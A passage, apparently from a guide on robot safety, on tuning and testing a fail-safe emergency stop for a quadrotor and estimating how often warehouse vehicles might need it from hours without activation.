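6. **Use the cost to keep the stop from acting too often.** At 1.6 metres per second, the stop has to brake the quadrotor 0.80 metres from an obstacle, but at 0.30 metres per second it can wait until 0.10 metres. If the planner slows down early in a strange room, the robot can pass through a narrow doorway without triggering the stop.
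7. **Test the stop with the uncertainty penalty switched off.** Otherwise, the planner may slow the robot before the stop has to act, and the test will reveal little about the stop. During normal use, record every case in which the stop acts although P̃ was low, and add it to the examples for testing σ.

A fail-safe stop that has never acted may still be necessary. If it has not acted in 3,000 hours of use, the robot could need it as often as once every 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet of 100 warehouse vehicles that each work 10 hours a day could have one collision a day without the stop.
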